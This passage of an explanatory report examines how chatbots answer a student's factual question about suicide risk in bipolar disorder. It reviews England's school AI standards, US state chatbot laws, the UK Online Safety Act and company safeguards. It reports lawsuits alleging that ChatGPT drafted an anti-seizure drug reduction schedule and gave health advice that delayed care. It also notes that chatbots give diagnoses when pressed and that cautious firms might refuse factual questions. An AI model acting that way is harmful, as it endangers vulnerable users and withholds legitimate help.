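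None of the lawsuits or studies described here links a suicide or suicide attempt to a single answer to a factual question in which the chatbot gave a wrong cause or left out a referral. The cases about young people's deaths involve repeated personal conversations, sometimes over months.

This is only weak reassurance, because harm from a single answer would be very hard to detect. A family that finds months of messages has evidence to take to a lawyer, but there would be almost no record of a student reading one discouraging paragraph while writing an essay. The student would probably also have read other discouraging things that week. One answer probably has little effect on most readers, but many students may ask the same question.

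The constructed reply could most directly harm a student with bipolar disorder by making them feel hopeless, if they took it to mean that nothing will help. The research on biological explanations of depression makes this plausible. Habib's father describes a similar belief, that his son's suffering followed from the kind of person he was, but says it came from several sessions with ChatGPT.

A student without a diagnosis might instead recognise their own mood swings in the reply and decide that they have the illness. They would then believe that its risk figure applies to them too, perhaps wrongly. This could help if it led them to see a doctor. It would be more worrying if they asked the chatbot for a diagnosis, since chatbots often give one when pressed.

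Chatbots may also delay help. Zuromski and colleagues argue that a warm, validating chatbot may leave young people feeling they already have enough support while their symptoms get worse. A Florida pastor makes a comparable claim about physical illness in a lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. A brief factual answer seems less likely than a long supportive conversation to replace a doctor or a friend. Leaving out a referral delays help only for students who would have acted on it, and nobody knows how many would.

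A student who takes lithium might stop after a chatbot tells them, accurately, that trials have not confirmed that it prevents suicide, but leaves out the danger of stopping. Suicidal acts become more common after people stop taking lithium, especially if they stop quickly. This last step, from stopping medication to harm, has better evidence than the last step of the other routes by which a chatbot's answer could cause harm.

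Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. The claim remains unproven. A personal schedule goes much further than a factual answer, but a student could ask for one in a single follow-up question. A chatbot that discusses whether a psychiatric drug works should therefore add that nobody should stop or reduce it without talking to the prescriber.

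## What do schools, governments and AI companies require of these replies?

Most rules for chatbots protect people who disclose distress, and few affect how a chatbot answers a factual question about suicide. England's standards for school products come closest to covering all three faults in the constructed reply, but they are guidance rather than law.

### England's standards for school products

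On 19 January 2026, the Department for Education added a section on mental health to *Generative AI*, its product safety standards for schools and colleges in England. Under this section, products should detect signs of distress, point the learner to suitable support and alert the safeguarding lead. Replies should always direct the learner to human help, such as a teacher, relative, friend or crisis service. A section on manipulation also rules out "portraying absolute, or unjustified confidence".

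The constructed reply would probably fail the referral requirement, because "seek support" does not tell the student whom to contact. Its sentence about serotonin is a fair example of unjustified confidence. But the standards list unjustified confidence among persuasive tactics such as flattery and guilt, so a supplier could argue that the rule covers only confidence meant to influence the user. The standards do not require dates or sources for figures, and the closest rule for the undated "20%" is a ban on misleading the user.

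Other clauses in the standards would change the reply in ways that may be unintended. By default, products should start with hints, ask for an attempt and show a complete solution only after the learner has made one. That is sensible for algebra, but a student who asks why people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide, because she is privately worried about her mother, would have to guess before getting a full answer. The standards allow exceptions in specific cases, and the only example they give is reviewing prior knowledge.

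Products should also avoid drawing learners into conversations about personal or emotionally sensitive topics. A question such as "Is this for coursework, or is it closer to home?" would probably break that rule because it invites the student to disclose something personal. A reply can still suggest a trusted person and a crisis line without breaking it.

### Whom the standards bind

The standards mainly address developers and the companies that supply schools. A supplier that builds its product on another company's model is still responsible for ensuring that the whole product complies. This rule is useful because models reached through an API answered far more of the highest-risk questions than the same companies' websites did.

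In *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'*, a report for the trade newspaper Schools Week, Chantler-Hicks describes the standards as "non-statutory", meaning that no law requires suppliers to meet them. But the Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), part of its training for staff, tells schools to "always follow" the standards. Soon after the new sections came out, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools would not yet meet them.

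The standards may become more binding. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government plans to run a certification scheme for educational technology, and could make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join. The department has also been working with Oxford researchers to collect imagined examples of products that pass, fail or are hard to judge (University of Oxford, *Call for Submissions*). A certifier will need such examples because much of the standards' wording can be interpreted in different ways.

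It is less clear whether ministers want chatbots in classrooms. Paul Waugh, the minister whose responsibilities include AI in education, said in November that schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Yet the standards list "personal tutors and chatbots" among the educational uses they cover.

The standards probably don't cover a pupil who asks the bipolar question at home on a personal ChatGPT or Gemini account, because they apply to products deployed, marketed or made accessible for education. The type of account matters more than the pupil's location, since filtering should work just as well when a pupil logs in to a school account on their own phone. But *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, suggests that children's chatbot use goes well beyond what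 their schools supply.

### When homework counts as a sign of distress

The standards list the signs of distress that a product should detect, including references to mental health conditions, mentions of suicide or self-harm, and spikes in night-time use. The question "Why do people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide?" contains the first two, and a pupil who types it at 11 p.m. because an essay is due in the morning may also show the third.

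Suppose teachers set this question as homework for 1,000 pupils, and they all type it into the school's chatbot. Assume that 20 of them need an adult to talk to them this week, and that a member of staff takes 10 minutes to read each alert and decide what to do. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

If the product alerts the safeguarding lead whenever a pupil mentions a mental illness or suicide, it sends 1,000 alerts, of which only 2% concern a pupil who needs help. Reading all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's full-time work.

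A more selective product could flag pupils only when they say something personal, such as "my brother has just come out of hospital". In a hypothetical case, 10 of the 20 pupils make such a remark and the product flags eight of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 pupils, or about 29.

| When the product sends an alert | Alerts | Pupils in need who are flagged | Pupils in need who are missed | Staff time |
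|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of mental illness or suicide | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 167 hours |
| Only when a pupil adds something personal | 37 | 8 | 12 | 6 hours |

The second product is much less burdensome, and 22% of its alerts are correct, but it misses 12 of the 20 pupils. Ten of those 12 typed only the same words as everyone else, so better software still couldn't identify them from that message.

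The first product's zero is misleading too. Staff are unlikely to read the nine-hundredth identical homework question closely, so they could easily overlook a pupil whose name was on the list. After so many false alarms, they could also learn to ignore the next alert, even if that pupil had written something far more worrying.

The result depends heavily on who counts as needing help. If staff wanted to speak to every pupil who had seriously considered suicide in the past year, the number could be nearer 160, based on the American surveys, and 16% of the first product's alerts would be correct. That would be a reason to offer support to the whole year group, which takes less time than reading 1,000 conversations.

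The standards allow a milder response than a safeguarding flag. They describe "tiered response actions", with links to support as a separate tier from flags, and do not require a flag for every sign on the list. A supplier could reasonably respond to the bipolar question with one line about where to get help, and flag only messages about the pupil. Teachers could also tell the system which sensitive topics they have set that week. However, a supplier that wants to avoid blame has a reason to flag everything and let the school decide which flags matter.

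### What the monitoring means for pupils

To send these alerts, a product must record what pupils type. The standards call for logs of prompts and responses, and for reports on how much each learner uses the product and how personal the exchanges are. Routine reports to teachers should describe that engagement without disclosing what the pupil wrote. Suppliers should store only the data they need, restrict who can see it and use it for nothing else. They should also assess the risks to pupils' data before release and throughout the product's life. Under the data regulator's code for children's services, which the standards cite, children should be told clearly if someone is monitoring them.

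These limits don't remove the harm of a false alarm. In the example, the first product would create 980 safeguarding alerts about pupils who were only doing their homework. Some of those alerts might stay on file, and a routine question might reveal to staff that a pupil has bipolar disorder.

Pupils who know about the alerts may also ask their questions elsewhere, for example through a personal account on their phone. The school would then miss the chance to notice them, and they would not get the counsellor's name that a school product could have given.

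### Should a chatbot be "non-validating"?

When a product detects distress, the standards call for language that is "non-validating and non-pathologising". "Non-pathologising" fairly clearly means that a chatbot should not treat a pupil's bad week as an illness. This requirement would also discourage the amateur diagnoses that chatbots often gave in tests with simulated teenagers.

"Non-validating" is harder to interpret, and the standards do not define it. In therapy, validating a feeling usually means treating it as understandable, without agreeing with every belief that comes with it. A counsellor can tell a student that exhaustion makes sense after weeks without sleep and still disagree that nothing will ever improve. The DistressBench rubrics, which clinicians wrote, award marks for compassion and for recognising distress, so a chatbot that avoided all validation could score badly.

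The standards may be meant only to stop chatbots from endorsing hopeless or delusional beliefs. Researchers who tested companion chatbots counted agreement with a hopeless belief as harmful, so on that reading their view is consistent with the standards. But a cautious supplier could take the wording literally and produce a chatbot that responds coldly. A student who writes "I don't see the point any more" might then get a list of services and no acknowledgement of what they said.

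Products should also avoid "I" statements, because these can give the impression of a person with feelings. This makes warm replies harder to write. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" would break the rule, though "That sounds very hard" would not. There is a good reason for the rule. In *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*, which introduced the new sections, Phillipson warned that a chatbot that imitates human social cues can lead children to trust it and confide in it too much. A better clause would have products acknowledge the feeling, avoid confirming the hopeless belief, and name someone who can help.

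### A school chatbot that alerts a counsellor

Some American schools already use products built around such alerts. The school district in Corsicana, Texas, for example, offers its students Alongside, a wellbeing app with a chatbot they can talk to about everyday problems. The app alerts a counsellor if a conversation suggests that a student may be in danger. Because students open a wellbeing app to talk about how they feel, its alerts are more likely to be about a real difficulty than alerts from a homework chatbot, which an essay question could set off.

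Accounts of how well such products work tend to come from the companies that sell them and the districts that buy them, which may be honest but also want the products to succeed. A count of alerts shows that the software is active, but not how many alerts were correct, how quickly a counsellor responded, whether staff already knew about the student, or whom the software missed. For example, the automatic scanner for Ash, a mental health chatbot, missed some users who were at risk.

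### California's law on companion chatbots

American states have passed laws faster than Congress has, and most of those laws deal with companion chatbots. The best known is the California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service.

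The law's definition of a companion chatbot may cover ChatGPT and Gemini. It includes any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", partly by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot that remembers earlier chats can arguably do that, even if its maker designed it for other work. The law exempts bots that people use *only* for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, but general-purpose chatbots have many other uses. Before the governor signed the law, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, an article from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the definition might also capture website chatbots and virtual assistants.

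Even if the law covers ChatGPT, it probably doesn't require a referral in the answer to the bipolar question. That duty applies when a user "expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm", and a student who asks about a statistic has not done so in the ordinary sense. The law also doesn't address the accuracy of risk figures or causes.

The law could still affect how chatbots answer. The protocol has to prevent "suicide … content", which the law doesn't define. The sensible reading is content that encourages suicide or helps someone attempt it. A cautious company might read it more broadly and refuse factual questions too, which the largest chatbots have mostly stopped doing.

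Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. These will be useful because companies have released very little data. But a company that attached a crisis line to every reply would report a very large number, and the count would not show whether anyone contacted the service.

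In September 2026 California enacted more laws on children, social media and chatbots. They include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026) and penalties for companies that harm children (Associated Press, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*, 2026). A session limit could interrupt the months of nightly conversation that bereaved families describe, but it would make little difference to a student who asks only one question.

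### Laws in other states

New York's law on AI companions came into force on 5 November 2025, before California's. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to crisis services, according to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick. Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*).

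*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states that had chatbot laws of this general kind by June 2026. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by the legislation-tracking company MultiState, gives the total as 12 but names the same 11. All 11 states require operators to make reasonable efforts to refer users who express suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington extend this requirement to self-harm connected with eating disorders.

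General-purpose chatbots are less likely to be covered by these laws than by California's. Most exempt systems whose primary purpose is something other than companionship, as MultiState explains, and several cover only chatbots that ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. Washington's law covers systems that create a "sustained human-like relationship" with the user, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). A student who has talked to ChatGPT every night for months would have a better case that it created such a relationship than one who has used it only for essays, who would have trouble showing this.

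Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health services (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). Those laws are unlikely to affect a chatbot's general explanation of bipolar disorder, because it is closer to a textbook entry than to treatment.

### The UK's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the live internet or let users share content with one another, but not standalone chatbots that only generate their own replies. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that two chatbots posing a similar risk can therefore have different protections. When Ofcom, which enforces the Act, looked into sexualised images that the chatbot Grok had created, it could investigate the social network X but could not treat the standalone Grok service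 in the same way.

ChatGPT and Gemini can both search the web, so the Act probably already covers them at least in part. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing the remaining gaps in its coverage. It is asking how to do this, not whether to, as Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Companies that then fail to deal with the risk of illegal content could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

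The proposals would not require a better answer to the bipolar question, because they concern illegal content, such as material that encourages or assists suicide. Services already under the Act must also keep children away from content that promotes suicide or gives instructions for it. Neither category includes an outdated percentage or an overconfident sentence about serotonin, so the constructed reply would be lawful in the UK before and after the change.

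| Law | Position in December 2026 | Does it cover a general-purpose chatbot? | Does it require anything of a factual answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Arguably, because of its broad definition | Probably not, unless the user expresses suicidal thoughts |
| New York, AI companions | In force | Only if the chatbot counts as a companion | No, the referral duty depends on signs of risk |
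| Oregon and Washington | Start on 1 January 2027 | Less likely, as both are aimed at companions | No, for the same reason |
| UK, Online Safety Act | In force, with an extension planned | Yes, if it searches the web or lets users share content | Only that it must not encourage or assist suicide |

### What the companies have promised

For a student on a personal account, the company's own rules therefore matter more than most of these laws. Companies can change their rules at any time and often have, so each rule below is listed with its date.

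In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people offline. When researchers turned the principles into a system prompt, chatbots failed fewer safety criteria overall but were no better at noticing indirect signs of suicide risk.

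In January 2026 OpenAI began to identify teenage ChatGPT users by estimating age from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day it is used. If a user's age is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which adults can remove by verifying their age. A 19-year-old who writes essays late at night might therefore get more cautious answers about suicide than a classmate.

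Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If ChatGPT detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of reviewers looks at the case and can alert the parents. Human review should filter out some of the false alarms that a school would otherwise have to handle. The bipolar question alone should not lead to an alert. The system does nothing for families who have not linked their accounts.

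Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, which rules out school pupils but not most university students. In December 2025 the company described a classifier, a separate program that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and can display a banner with details of local crisis services. The banner can appear even if the model's reply doesn't include a referral, but only when the classifier finds signs of risk, and a plain coursework question may show none. Other companies can build products for children on Claude if they add their own safeguards, and the Department for Education's standards then apply to suppliers in England.

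Google allows teenagers to use Gemini, and younger children if a parent permits it, with stricter content limits for users under 18. On school accounts, administrators decide whether pupils can use Gemini, and Google has said that it does not train its models on their conversations. These settings do not add the name of the school's counsellor to Gemini's replies.

Google has also made one of the few promises about factual accuracy. When it opened Bard (now Gemini) to teenagers in 2023, it said the chatbot would automatically check its answer against material on the web the first time a teenager asked a factual question. This check might catch an invented number, but it would be less likely to catch "up to 20%", because a search for the suicide risk in bipolar disorder could easily appear to confirm that figure.
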